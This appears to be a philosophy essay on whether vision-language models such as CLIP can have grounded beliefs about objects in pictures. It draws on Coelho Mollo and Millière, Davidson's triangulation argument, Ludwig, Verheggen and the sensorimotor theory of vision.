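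The conditions don't require accuracy. A prey animal may often take a harmless rustle for a predator, because a false alarm is much less dangerous than a missed predator, but its alarm state is still about predators. By the same reasoning, a model that often mistakes kennels for dogs could still have states that are about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of the history condition. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to be exactly those of a trained model. On their view, the trained model's states can be about things in the world, but the duplicate's can't because nothing selected them for anything. Yet both would give the same replies to the same pictures. An interpretationist, who attributes beliefs to make sense of behaviour, would have as much reason to attribute them to the duplicate as to the trained model. So if the interpretationist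 is right about what belief is, the history condition is much less plausible as a condition on belief.

### Matching pictures with captions

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the two conditions to argue that some models trained on pictures are worse candidates for referential grounding than a chatbot trained only on text. Their main example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which scores how well a picture and a piece of text match but doesn't write anything. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), which uses CLIP for an artificial agent's vision, reports that CLIP processes images with one network and texts with another, and that it was trained on about 400 million image-text pairs.

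CLIP learns from batches of pairs. For each batch of N pairs, the two networks turn every image and every caption into a vector, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption. OpenCLIP's *contrastive learning*, a documentation page for an open-source version, gives the quantity that training tries to reduce as the average of two parts. Written as a formula, it is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

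where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j, multiplied by a scaling factor. The fraction inside the first logarithm is the probability that the model would pick the right caption for image i out of all N captions. The fraction inside the other is the probability that it would pick the right image for caption i.

Suppose there are only two pairs, and the correct matches have a similarity of 2 and the incorrect ones 0. The probability of each correct match is then e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and L is about 0.13. If all four similarities were equal, each probability would be 0.5 and L would be about 0.69. Training changes the weights to lower L, which makes each image more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others.

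How much a model learns about dogs from matching captions to pictures depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch has two pictures, and the caption for one is "a dog beside its kennel". If the other picture shows a cat on a sofa, the kennel is enough to find the match, but if it shows an empty kennel, the model has to detect the dog.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière called models like CLIP poor candidates for referential grounding. CLIP can meet the information condition, because people photographed real things and described the photographs. It has trouble meeting the history condition, because training rewards the model only for matching images with captions. If the captions called every wolf a dog, training would reward the model for matching pictures of wolves with "dog". The 2025 revision keeps this verdict, arguing that nothing obvious in CLIP's training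 selects for tracking the world beyond what the matching requires.

But matching may require a lot. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough for grounding. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which player holds each square. When researchers altered one of these states to assign a piece to the other player, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Tracking the board was an efficient way to predict moves, so training kept the states that tracked it.

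Something similar could be true of CLIP. A real dog is often the common cause of a photograph and of the word "dog" in its caption, and a model that picks out dogs will match the two more reliably than one that doesn't. If tracking a hidden common cause can give Othello-GPT grounding, it is hard to see why it would give CLIP none. But Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to constrained domains such as games, which have fixed rules and a fixed set of pieces. Captioned photographs from the internet are much messier, so CLIP is a weaker case than Othello-GPT. That seems to be a reason to doubt that CLIP has grounding, but not to deny it outright.

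Unlike CLIP, many models that answer questions about pictures contain a language model. Flamingo and LLaVA, for example, each connect an existing language model to an image encoder. Training changed the connection but left the language model's weights frozen. According to the 2025 revision, a model built this way inherits whatever grounding the language model got from text, and the connection adds none.

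A history of predicting text might be enough to ground a model's use of the word "bowl" in general. It can't be enough to ground a belief about the particular bowl behind the chair in a picture, because no training text mentions that bowl. Such a belief requires the image to produce a state that represents the bowl in front of the camera, and predicting text doesn't make any state represent it.

### Rewarding right answers

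Coelho Mollo and Millière exempt chatbots from their doubts because developers usually put them through a further stage of training, which CLIP doesn't have. The 2023 version relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the people rank true answers above false ones, success depends on how the world is, and an answer that doesn't fit the world fails at something the training selected the chatbot to do.

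The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects, in a passage that the 2025 revision quotes, that this gives a rather marginal procedure too much importance. He argues that models are impressive mainly because of the long training on text that comes before it, and that it would be odd if a brief final adjustment determined whether a model means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they weren't trying to explain why the models are impressive, and that simple animals have meaningful states but do nothing very impressive with them. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that grounding has less to do with a model's abilities than many people would have expected.

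Their argument concerns answers in general, not specifically answers about pictures, but the method isn't limited to text. A developer can give a model a picture, ask whether there is a dog in it, and reward the correct reply. Training vision-language models this way has become common since Shanahan wrote, though developers often publish too little to show how much of this training a particular model received.

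A model with that kind of training seems to meet both conditions. Its states carry information about the scene because the scene caused the pixels, and training kept those states because the information led to correct answers. With the 1,000 pictures above, a state that tracked kennels would earn a reward 960 times, while a state that tracked dogs would earn one every time, so training would keep the second state because it tracked dogs. The model goes through this training without moving itself or anything else.

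It is also close to the system that Shanahan imagined, which checks its statements about an image and learns to stop making the false ones. The main difference is that the checking normally ends before anyone uses the model. This doesn't affect the history condition, which concerns only how the state arose. But Shanahan also requires a continuing ability to update, and the model's updates still last for only one conversation.

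### Dogs or pixel patterns?

A state that isn't about kennels could be about dogs, but it could also be about the pattern at the sensor, which here is the pixel values in the file. The dog in the yard is the distal cause of the model's reply, and the pattern is the proximal cause. We need a reason to say that the model's state represents the dog and not the pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this possibility in a blog post looking back on their paper. They write that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns in pixel space.

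If a state represented whatever it correlated with best, a model's states would represent patterns of pixels rather than dogs, because the model responds to the pixels whether or not a dog produced them. By the same reasoning, a dog's visual states would represent the light on its retina rather than the bowl on the floor, since they correlate better with the light. Yet nobody concludes that the dog has only ever seen its own retinas. Whatever lets an animal's visual states represent objects might let a model's states do so too.

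Dogs can produce a huge number of different pixel patterns. A white poodle facing the camera in snow and a black labrador lying in the shade may have hardly a pixel value in common. If a single state in the model responds to both images, and to thousands of others, "dog" is a short description of what they share, whereas a description in terms of pixels would be a very long list. This is one reason to say that the state represents dogs, though a critic could still insist on the list. Training gives another reason, because a developer who rewards correct answers about dogs rewards them whichever pattern led to them.

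The two descriptions also differ on what counts as an error. Suppose a vision-language model is given a picture of a very lifelike replica of a spaniel in a shop window, and it writes "dog". Its state is wrong if it represents dogs, but correct if it represents a pattern of pixels, since the pattern is there. Training can favour the first description by including a few such pictures with the correct answer, "no dog", which has to come from somebody who knew more than the picture shows.

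An intermediate possibility, which seems more realistic than the pixel one, is that a model's states are about what pictures depict, with no commitment to anything having stood in front of a camera. People often ask models what is in a picture, and the expected answer for a cartoon of a dog is "a dog". A model that learned mainly from such questions might represent only what pictures show. It could then register that a picture shows a blue bowl, which could also be true of a drawing, without having a belief about the bowl in the kitchen. To form that belief from the picture, it has to treat the picture as evidence that there is a blue bowl in the kitchen. A model can learn the difference if its training includes questions that depend on it, such as whether a picture is a photograph or whether the room really looked that way.

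Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a theory of content has to settle every such choice in advance. In a footnote to the 2025 revision, they say traditional worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. In their blog post, they say a good theory for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which internal states are involved, and help us predict what happens when we change those states. By those standards, "dog" is usually a better account of what a state represents than "this pattern of pixels", because it lets us predict what the model will output for the next picture.

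They also warn that the best description might match no human concept, because a model could track a feature that was useful in training but cuts across our categories. The kennel detector is a crude example, and a real model could have a state for something like "dog, or the sort of place where people photograph dogs". That state would be connected to the world, but "dog" would be the wrong word for what it was connected to.

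### When a robot reaches for the cup

A robot can find out more directly that it was wrong. If it mistakes a printed picture of a cup for a real cup and tries to pick it up, the attempt will fail, whatever anyone says about the picture. Motor action therefore seems to have a special role in tying a state to an object rather than to the object's appearance.

Attaching a robot body to a language model doesn't automatically have this effect. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, paired a robot with a language model. Given a request to clear up a spill, the language model scored steps, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate component used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible, and the system combined the two scores to choose a step. The language model learned nothing from whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body added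 nothing to the model's grounding. Shanahan is just as wary, noting that the language model had learned from text alone and that the robot's use of language was very limited.

Unlike vision-language models, vision-language-action models learn to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, so perception and movement belong to the same learned system. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples. They say that these models' training combines images and language with recorded movements and information about the position of the robot's own body. Some of the models' internal states persist because they help choose actions that change the world in the intended way. The 2025 revision treats this as a standard of success in addition to any grounding the model inherits from its language component.

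The details of the training also matter here. Insofar as a robot model learns to copy recorded movements, its immediate target is the recording, much as CLIP's target is the caption. The model would be selected for doing what the human demonstrator did, and the cup would be involved because the demonstrator was reaching for it. A model rewarded for getting hold of the cup is a clearer case. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière discussed one such case, an agent in a virtual world that was rewarded for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". They had little doubt that its words for the virtual objects were grounded.

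Acting helps in that case because success depends on the object and not on its appearance, but there are other ways to arrange that. The correct answer about a picture of a cup could come from someone who drank from it, and the correct answer about a picture of a stove could come from a thermometer. In both cases the model would learn to be right about the thing itself, though somebody else would have made the contact. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, then, motor action is one good source of the history that a state needs, but not the only one. They still hold in the blog post that neither image input nor a body is necessary or sufficient.

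### Who decides that the answer is right?

All of this depends heavily on people, who took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided which answers deserved a reward. One might therefore say that the model's states have no content of their own, only content derived from human labellers. Shanahan makes a similar point about text-only models, whose symbols he considers grounded only "indirectly and parasitically" through the humans who produced the training data.

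Two readers made the objection more sharply in comments under the blog post. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that meaning comes from outside these systems, from the people who supply the data, set the targets and interpret the results. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks a more complicated causal story would not add understanding. Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they behave successfully, and that in that case too, people judge the success.

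Coelho Mollo and Millière's main reply, in the 2025 revision, is that how a state came to be about something is a separate question from whether it is about it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium. They learned the concept through a long chain of teaching and testimony, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. If borrowing a concept this way removed its content, most of what people think about history, physics and distant countries would have no content.

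A sniffer dog is perhaps a closer comparison. A handler decides which smells earn a reward, and the dog may have no idea why anyone cares about explosives. Yet after training, the state that makes the dog sit beside a suitcase is its own, and that state responds to explosives whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. The comparison is imperfect because the dog could smell things before it met the handler, whereas a model's states have no comparable history before training. But it shows that people can set the standard for a state's success without the state's content existing only in their minds.

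Photographs also reduce how much a model borrows from other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model may learn some properties, such as shape, more directly from an image than from language. The model still gets the name "bowl" from other people, as a child does.

The thermometer case needs a different answer, because a thermometer may well meet the two conditions. Engineers design thermometers to carry information about temperature, and they keep the designs that do so. This is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, since they don't claim that a grounded state amounts to knowledge, understanding or a mind. Edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without knowing anything about them. Belief requires more, including some effect on what the holder infers, says or does. So a critic can accept that training on pictures gives a model states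 that are about dogs and still deny that the model believes anything about dogs.

Labelling errors can make it unclear what a model's state was selected to track. Suppose everyone who labels the pictures mistakes coyotes for dogs. Training will then reward "dog" for coyotes, and the resulting state will fit what the labellers call dogs better than it fits dogs. The history condition doesn't clearly settle whether the state was selected to track dogs, with some mistaken examples in training, or to track the labellers' verdicts, since the two differ only where the labellers are wrong. Yet the labeller also helps to make the dog the thing the model's answer is about, by responding to the dog and ignoring the pixels. This is close to the role that Davidson gives to a second creature in triangulation.

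## Can a model that sees but does not act take part in triangulation?

A labeller who rewards the word "dog" only for pictures of dogs helps to settle what a model's word is about. Davidson gave other people a much larger role, arguing that a creature can have beliefs only if it has talked with someone about things they can both perceive. If he was right, a vision-language model must be able to talk with a speaker about an object they both perceive, and movement matters only if this requires it.

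### From surprise to language

An early version of the argument appeared in *Rational Animals* (1982). *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) sets out the argument's three premises. They concern propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, which are attitudes towards something that could be true or false.

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has many beliefs in the background.
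2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.

It follows that only creatures with a language have beliefs. The second premise is the least obvious, since a dog seems able to believe that its bowl is full without having any idea of what a belief is. Davidson defended the premise with an example about surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, my surprise involves noticing that things were not as I believed. To have a belief, he thought, I need some grasp of the difference between what I believe and how things are. According to *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (Couto, 2022), Davidson conceded that critics could question the second and third premises.

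He had no proof of the third premise, so he offered an analogy with surveying. Someone bolted to the ground can tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. Someone who can walk about can sight the tree from two places and measure the baseline between them. If the baseline has length b and the two lines of sight make angles α and β with it, the tree's distance from the baseline is

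d = b · sin α · sin β / sin(α + β)

With a baseline of 10 metres and two angles of 45 degrees, for example, the tree is 5 metres from the baseline. In Davidson's analogy, two speakers stand at the ends of the baseline, which is their shared language, and they get from it the idea that things are a certain way regardless of what either of them thinks.

The analogy with surveying does not count against a vision-language model merely because the model cannot move. Movement matters only in the surveying half of the analogy, and even there two fixed cameras a known distance apart would be enough. In the other half, the second viewpoint belongs to another speaker, and moving around cannot provide it.

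### Two jobs for a second creature

Davidson's *What Thought Requires* (2001) contains a fuller argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To believe that something is a lion is to class it as a lion, which is more than reacting to lions in a special way. Earthworms react to warmth without having the concept of warmth.
2. A creature that classes things must be able to recognise that it might have classed them wrongly.
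3. Nothing about a lone creature's reactions settles which of their many causes they are reactions to, or which of them are mistakes.
4. A second creature that reacts to the same things, and to the first creature's reactions, can supply what is missing.
5. Reactions are still not enough, because a concept also needs logical connections to many other concepts, and those require a language.

The third step contains two separate problems, so the second creature has two jobs.

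One purpose of triangulation is to pick out the cause that a thought is about. When someone sees a lion, light travels from the lion to the eye, nerves fire, and a belief forms. The philosopher Tyler Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about whatever normally causes it. Davidson objected that the light and the nerve firings are normal causes too. We have a word for lions and none for the pattern of nerve firings they produce, but that fact about us can't explain how anyone came to have the concept of a lion. The objection also weakens one argument that a model's state represents dogs and not pixel patterns, namely that "dog" is a much shorter description, since it is shorter because we already have the word. A second observer narrows the choice of causes, because the two observers don't share nerve firings or incoming light, and the nearest cause they do share is the lion.

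Triangulation's other role is to give a creature the idea that it could be wrong. Davidson's example is an octopus trained to tell the letter V from the letter W. If it picks the wrong letter, its trainers will call that a mistake, but its behavior fits some other rule, and nothing shows that it was trying to follow theirs. Now suppose two people both hide behind trees whenever they see a lion, and each can see the other hide. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and for the first time their reactions differ. Davidson says the idea of error could arise in this kind of situation, but the situation alone doesn't supply it. People master the idea when they learn to explain their errors, for instance by saying that what looked like an oasis was a mirage.

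Hiding behind a tree is a motor action, but in the story it serves as a reaction that the other person can notice. Shouting "lion" would work just as well. In a passage that Ludwig quotes from another essay, Davidson says that where language is involved, the reactions the two people notice are verbal.

### The nearest shared cause

In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (2020), Ludwig doubts that a second creature can determine which cause a thought is about. He imagines two people watching the news on television who exclaim at the same moment. Their exclamations have many common causes, including the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and some event on the other side of the world. Choosing the nearest one doesn't help, he points out, because that is the light in front of the screen, which is not what the viewers are thinking about.

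Ludwig also objects that causal facts alone don't determine which similarities count. When we interpret someone, we rely on our own sense of what is similar and assume the other person shares it. That assumption is well supported for other human beings, but Ludwig sees no reason to extend it to every possible thinker.

These objections seem right if triangulation has to fix content by itself. Davidson made the somewhat weaker claim that triangulation tends to pick out the right cause for creatures that already have a network of concepts. The television viewers can think about the distant event because they know what a news report is, so their other concepts play a large part in fixing what they are thinking about.

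Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, defends Davidson by dividing the first job into two problems. The distance problem is whether a creature is responding to the lion or to something nearer, such as the light. The aspect problem is which feature of the lion it is responding to. Animals without language can solve the distance problem by what she calls primitive triangulation, as two lions might when they stalk the same gazelle. But pointing at a blue bowl doesn't show whether "that" means the bowl, its colour or its shape. Verheggen argues that only the thinkers themselves can settle this, by deciding which things count as alike, and that to do so they must be able to tell what seems alike from what is alike. So on her account, neither job can be done without the other, and only speakers can do them.

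Davidson's rule about the nearest shared cause makes it less clear that a question about a photographed object is about the object itself. Suppose a user finds a picture of a kitchen online and asks a model about the bowl in it. The nearest thing that affects both the user and the model is the image file. If the user is instead standing in the kitchen while a camera sends the model pictures of it, the user's line of sight and the camera's meet at the bowl, so the same question is much more clearly about the bowl. The first conversation might still be about a bowl, as the television viewers' conversation is about a distant event, but the viewers had learned to talk about things in front of them before they talked about things on screens.

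### Disagreeing with oneself

Ludwig objects to the second job because a lone thinker can discover its own mistakes. In his example, he takes something on a hillside for a man, walks towards it, and two minutes later sees a small withered tree. Since he also believes that men don't turn into trees, he has to give up one of his beliefs.

Verheggen replies that a solitary creature would always be the only judge of whether it was right. Her example, which Ludwig quotes, concerns someone who returns to a blackberry bush and finds no berries. It could be the same bush, now picked clean, or a different bush that she reached by a wrong turn. Whichever answer she chooses will be right as far as she is concerned. If a companion disagrees, the two of them have to settle the matter in a way that doesn't depend on either one's word.

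Ludwig answers, in a parenthesis, that wrong decisions have consequences for someone who acts on them. A person who mistakenly blames a wrong turn will go looking for the right one and never find it. Motor action could matter to the argument here, because both of Ludwig's lone thinkers can correct themselves by moving, one by walking up to the tree and the other by searching for the bush. A vision-language model can't do either, so it gets a second view only when somebody provides one. That makes the model more dependent on a partner than a person is, but Davidson already required a partner. Neither Ludwig's position nor Verheggen's implies that a thinker needs both movement and conversation to get the idea of error, since Ludwig allows either and Verheggen accepts only conversation.

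Ludwig also asks what a second person could add. He imagines Robin, an exact duplicate of an ordinary adult, who comes into existence by chance on a desert island. She builds a shelter, lays out stones to spell "help" and would speak good English to any visitor. The natural interpretation of her behaviour gives her ordinary beliefs, but if some bizarre interpretation fits equally well, nothing settles what she thinks. If a companion, Friday, comes into existence in the same way, a matching bizarre interpretation will fit him too, and the two interpretations will presumably still fit when Robin and Friday meet and start to argue about blackberries. So if neither has definite thoughts alone, meeting each other doesn't give them any.

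Verheggen thinks Ludwig starts from the wrong place by describing the pair from outside, as patterns of behaviour. She asks how the pair themselves could come to distinguish what seems right from what is right. She says we can explain this only from within a conversation, and that nobody could work out what the pair mean without talking to them. This protects the argument, but it also means that if one of the pair is a machine, a detached observer can't tell us whether it is a speaker at all.

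Ludwig and Verheggen disagree about whether a thinker must actually have communicated, which matters for models. Ludwig thinks Davidson could keep almost everything he wanted if he required only the capacity to speak to others and interpret them. A model answering a question about a single photograph might have that capacity, even if nobody else is looking at the same scene. On Verheggen's view, the capacity isn't enough, and the model must have used words with a partner about things that were there for both of them.

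### What Davidson required of machines

Davidson discussed computers in two essays from 1990. *Turing's Test* concerns Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its typed answers. Davidson accepts that if an object gives sensible answers in English, thought must be responsible for them somewhere, but the thought could be a programmer's. The interrogator can't tell what the object means, if it means anything, without seeing how its words connect to things in the world. Davidson objects that Turing hid too much of the outside of the machine, and he has no wish to look inside. The interrogator needs to see how the object's responses depend on events and things that both of them can observe.

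Davidson then considers a machine that sounds rather like a vision-language model. It has a program and sensing devices, and when someone asks about a dog within range of its sensors, it responds "That's a dog." Davidson denies that this shows it means anything. We assume that a person who calls dogs "dogs" learned to do so from dogs, but the computer might have been built to respond that way. To illustrate, he imagines creatures called cogs, which look exactly like dogs. Someone who had learned the word "dog" only from cogs would apply it to the first real dog she met, and she would be mistaken, because her word means cog. A computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by "dog" either, and Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything else.

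*Representation and Interpretation* discusses what an artefact would need in order to think. Davidson doesn't care what it is made of, and says he wouldn't change his mind about Daniel Dennett's beliefs if he learned that Dennett was made of silicon chips. But an artefact must be able to learn, must have learned from causal interactions with the world, and must have a great many beliefs and desires. A computer can display the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it doesn't know this unless it knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. Similarly, a chess program doesn't want to win unless it wants other things too and understands what winning is in general.

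These essays and the triangulation argument together yield eight requirements. The table applies them to a text-only model, a model that has received one photograph of a bowl, a model on a live video call with someone who points at the bowl and corrects the model, and a dog.

| Demand | Text-only model | Model with a photograph | Model on a video call | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to an object that someone else also responds to | No, only to shared text | Partly, since the picture may be all they share | Yes | Yes |
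| Responds to the other's responses to the object | Only to written reports of them | Only to written reports of them | Yes, to words and pointing | Yes, to pointing and tone of voice |
| Lets an observer see how its responses depend on the object | No | Partly, if the observer changes the picture | Yes, if the observer moves the bowl | Yes |
| Has learned from causal contact with such objects | Only through what people wrote | Yes, if training on photographs counts | Yes, if training on photographs counts | Yes |
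| Has many related beliefs | It has the information | It has the information | It has the information | Hard to say |
| Has many desires | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Apparently |
| Can recognise and explain its mistakes | In words, with no object to check | In words, against one fixed view | In words, against the object | It can't explain them |
| Has a language | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently | No |

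None of Davidson's requirements is for movement as such. He comes closest in *Turing's Test*, where he says that great differences in mobility, size or expressiveness would limit communication and thought, because we would find such a creature hard to understand. In the same passage he says that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree. He also says that watching a machine interact with the world is the easiest way to find out what its words refer to, which leaves room for other ways. The dog moves about freely and handles its bowl every day, but it still falls short of what Davidson requires because it has no language.

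The demand for desires is the one most closely tied to action, because on Davidson's view we explain what people do by their desires and beliefs together. But the ability to move wouldn't give a model desires, since industrial robots move and have none.

### On the call

Suppose a user shows a model the kitchen floor through a phone camera, points at a dog's bowl and asks what is in it. The model says dry dog food. The user says no and tilts the phone for a closer view. The model replies that they are pebbles, and that it mistook them for food because they were small and brown and in a dog's bowl.

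Everything in Davidson's triangle seems to be there, although the user does all the moving and the model contributes only words. The bowl affects both the user and the model, by separate routes. The user responds to what the model says about it, and the model responds to the user's pointing and to the "no". A quick gesture could fall between two video frames, but a finger held steady will show up. The model also gives the sort of explanation that Davidson counted as mastery of the idea of error.

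The example resembles one that Shanahan used to show what chatbots lack. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) says that the original home of the word "belief" is a scene in which someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water, then speaks and acts differently because of what they found. A simple chatbot can't go and look in the pot. Shanahan thinks talk of belief needs fewer caveats as a system gains visual input, then a wider range of actions, and then a physical or virtual body. On a video call, the model still can't go to the pot, but it can ask the user to hold the phone above it and can change its answer when the picture arrives. On Shanahan's scale, this probably falls between receiving a picture and controlling a robot.

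Perhaps the model on the call changed its answer only because the user said "no", and would have done so whatever was in the bowl. That would be a serious problem on Verheggen's account, which requires partners to settle disagreements in a way that doesn't depend on the word of one of them. If the model always gives in, the user alone decides what is correct, just as the solitary blackberry picker does. The user could test this by objecting when the model is right. If the model answered "I can still see dog food, could you bring the camera closer?", it would be using the contents of the bowl to settle the disagreement, but if it apologised and agreed, it would be responding to the user and hardly at all to the bowl.

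### Do photographs count as a history?

The computer in *Turing's Test* fails mainly because of its past. Someone who knew about dogs helped build it, but dogs themselves had no part in shaping its responses. Dogs did help shape the responses of a vision-language model trained on photographs, because light from real dogs produced the pictures and the pictures changed the weights. If all the pictures had shown cogs, by Davidson's reasoning the model's word "dog" would apply to cogs.

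Davidson's own examples suggest that records of dogs may give a model enough contact with them, even if it has never dealt with a dog. He says that thoughts about stars, squid or sawdust must trace back causally to samples. Nobody has handled a distant star, and for the faintest ones an image is the only contact anyone has had. If astronomers can have thoughts about those stars, the required contact can be one-way and can pass through a camera. Davidson also implies that exchanging letters with a person can be enough to know them. That may even help the case for text-only models a little, although every link they have to a dog passes through somebody's description.

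The computer also lacks any memory of dogs. A trained model usually can't recall the particular pictures that shaped it, but most adults can't recall the dogs from which they learned the word either. Both keep a way of responding that dogs helped to form, so photographs seem to meet Davidson's demand for causal contact with dogs. This demand is simpler than Coelho Mollo and Millière's because it concerns where the use of a word came from, while theirs concerns the function for which training kept a state.

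Learning a word from a teacher requires interaction with the teacher as well as contact with the object. Couto quotes a passage in which Davidson describes a teacher and a learner who each respond both to the situation and to each other. Captioned photographs provide only part of this, because the people who wrote the captions never saw the model's output. When training also uses human feedback on the model's answers, the model and the people respond to each other, though often indirectly. Such training fits Davidson's description of early word learning surprisingly well.

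Ludwig would say that this inquiry into the past is unnecessary. He argues in his 2011 paper that having a concept depends on what someone can now do with it, however they came to have that ability. Davidson held the opposite view, and denied that a chance duplicate of himself, created when lightning struck a swamp, would have any thoughts.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts need a causal history but argues that Davidson drew the wrong conclusion from this. His example is Robo-John, who behaves exactly like a man called John but was formed in a sandstorm. Robo-John can't think about Plato because he has no connection to him, and when he says that Plato was wise, he is referring to nobody. Kuczynski argues that it doesn't follow that Robo-John can't think. He compares him to a brain kept alive in a vat, which could still dream, do mathematics and think that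 some four-legged creature was moving about. The concept of a leg, he says, is the concept of something with a certain function, and one can grasp it without any contact with a leg.

Kuczynski's argument seems a fair criticism of the step from "it can't think about dogs" to "it can't think". It is less convincing as support for the claim that machines think, though he doesn't offer it for that purpose. We readily suppose that a brain in a vat thinks because we know that brains do, and someone who doubts that computers think can accept everything he says about brains. His argument also doesn't cover the belief that this bowl is full, because that belief is about a particular object and needs a causal link to it. A camera can provide that link.

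### Correction that lasts for one conversation

A correction made on the call disappears with the context, unlike one made during training. Does it count as learning?

In a passage that Couto quotes, Davidson says that correcting behaviour, even when the correction lasts, doesn't teach anyone that the behaviour is incorrect. He compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. Reinforcement learning looks like a clear case of this. It makes a model less likely to call pebbles dog food, but that doesn't show that the model has any idea of a mistake.

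The correction on the call is different because it comes in words, with a second look at the object, and the model can reply by saying what misled it. That is nearer to what Davidson wanted, even though the correction doesn't last. The model's belief about this bowl lasts only as long as the conversation, so the correction doesn't need to last longer. People with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, but during it they can be wrong about what is on the table, find out and say so, and we still take them to have beliefs about the table.

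The two kinds still differ. *Representation and Interpretation* requires that an artefact can learn and has learned, and Davidson was presumably thinking of one continuous process, in which a child's early corrections build up into a grasp of the difference between how things look and how they are. A model gets its phrases for admitting mistakes from training text in which people admit theirs, so a sceptic could say that its reply about the pebbles only copies the form of an admission. The best answer available is to change what is in the bowl and see whether the model's explanation changes too. If the model would mention different features for a bowl of acorns, its admission is about what is in the bowl, wherever it learned the phrasing. So the correction on the call seems to count as learning, at least about this bowl.

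### A limit on belief or a limit on evidence

Couto reads Davidson's arguments as showing that we can never confirm that creatures without language think, which leaves open that they do. Many people will feel surer that dogs have beliefs than that Davidson's premises are true, and on this reading they can accept both. Suppose Fido wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. We can explain the wagging by saying Fido believes that his owner is home, or that the President is home, and nothing Fido does will show which is right. Likewise, adult vervet monkeys seem to correct young ones that give the wrong alarm call, but we can't tell by watching them whether they recognise a mistake or only adjust their behaviour.

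Some of the texts support this. Couto points out that in an early essay Davidson described his case as a proposal that we need not accept. *What Thought Requires* is harder to reconcile with it, because Davidson says there that a creature that can't entertain the idea of being wrong has no thoughts, and that certainly no machine has them. Verheggen also rejects the weaker reading for solitary creatures. She thinks there is no fact about what such a creature is responding to, rather than a fact we can't discover. Couto's version is easier to believe, but it seems to revise Davidson's later position.

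If the limit is only on our evidence, a model that fails some of the demands might still have beliefs. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, similarly concludes that we can't tell whether language models think while we lack a shared world in which to observe them. She suggests that a robot with a body might share such a world with us, and so might a model with several kinds of input.

On a video call, we can ask a vision-language model what it takes a bowl to be and watch its answers change as we move the bowl. Neither requires the model to move. We can't ask a dog what it takes its bowl to be, though we can watch it respond to the bowl, and we can ask a text-only model anything but can't watch its answers change as we move the bowl. Davidson does assume that the partner in a conversation perceives the object they are discussing. He says little about what perceiving requires, except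 that the details of the sense organs don't matter, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people.

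## Does seeing itself require movement?

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that only a creature with certain bodily skills can perceive anything. If they are right, a vision-language model doesn't see, so describing it as seeing without acting is a mistake.

The best-known version of this view is the sensorimotor theory of the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) describes seeing as a way of exploring the world. Its central notion is the sensorimotor contingency, a rule that links a movement to the change in sensation it produces. Some of these rules depend on the eye. When the eye turns, the image on the retina shifts the other way, and when the body moves forward, the image expands. Other rules depend on the object, as when turning a jug brings its handle into view. On this account,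 an animal sees only while it is exploring its surroundings in ways that follow these rules and using its mastery of them.

Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, compares seeing to touch rather than to taking a photograph. A blind person perceives a cluttered room by tapping around it with a cane. A photographer may have to carry the camera up a hill, but the carrying is not part of the picture. A vision-language model fits the photographic idea almost perfectly, since somebody else carries the camera and the model gets only the picture.

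The theory doesn't exclude machines as such. O'Regan and Noë's example of mastery is a missile guidance system. When the missile turns left, the target shifts to the right in its sights, and a working system adjusts to such changes. For visual awareness, they also require the perceiver to use this mastery in thought, planning or speech. A driver busy talking to a friend may steer by the car ahead without being aware that it is red. A vision-language model is nearly the opposite of the missile, because it can report that the car is red but makes no movements to which the rules could apply.

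### The tilted plate

Suppose a round plate lies on a table and someone looks at it from a chair. If the viewer is far enough away for perspective to make little difference, the plate's outline is an ellipse with height

h = d · cos θ

where d is the plate's diameter and θ is the angle between the line of sight and a line straight up from the plate. If the plate is 30 centimetres across and θ is 60 degrees, the outline is 30 centimetres wide and 15 high. An oval platter of that size, tipped up to face the viewer squarely, would have the same outline.

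If the viewer stands up and θ falls to 30 degrees, the round plate's outline grows to about 26 centimetres high. The platter's outline shrinks to about 13 centimetres because the platter no longer faces the viewer squarely.

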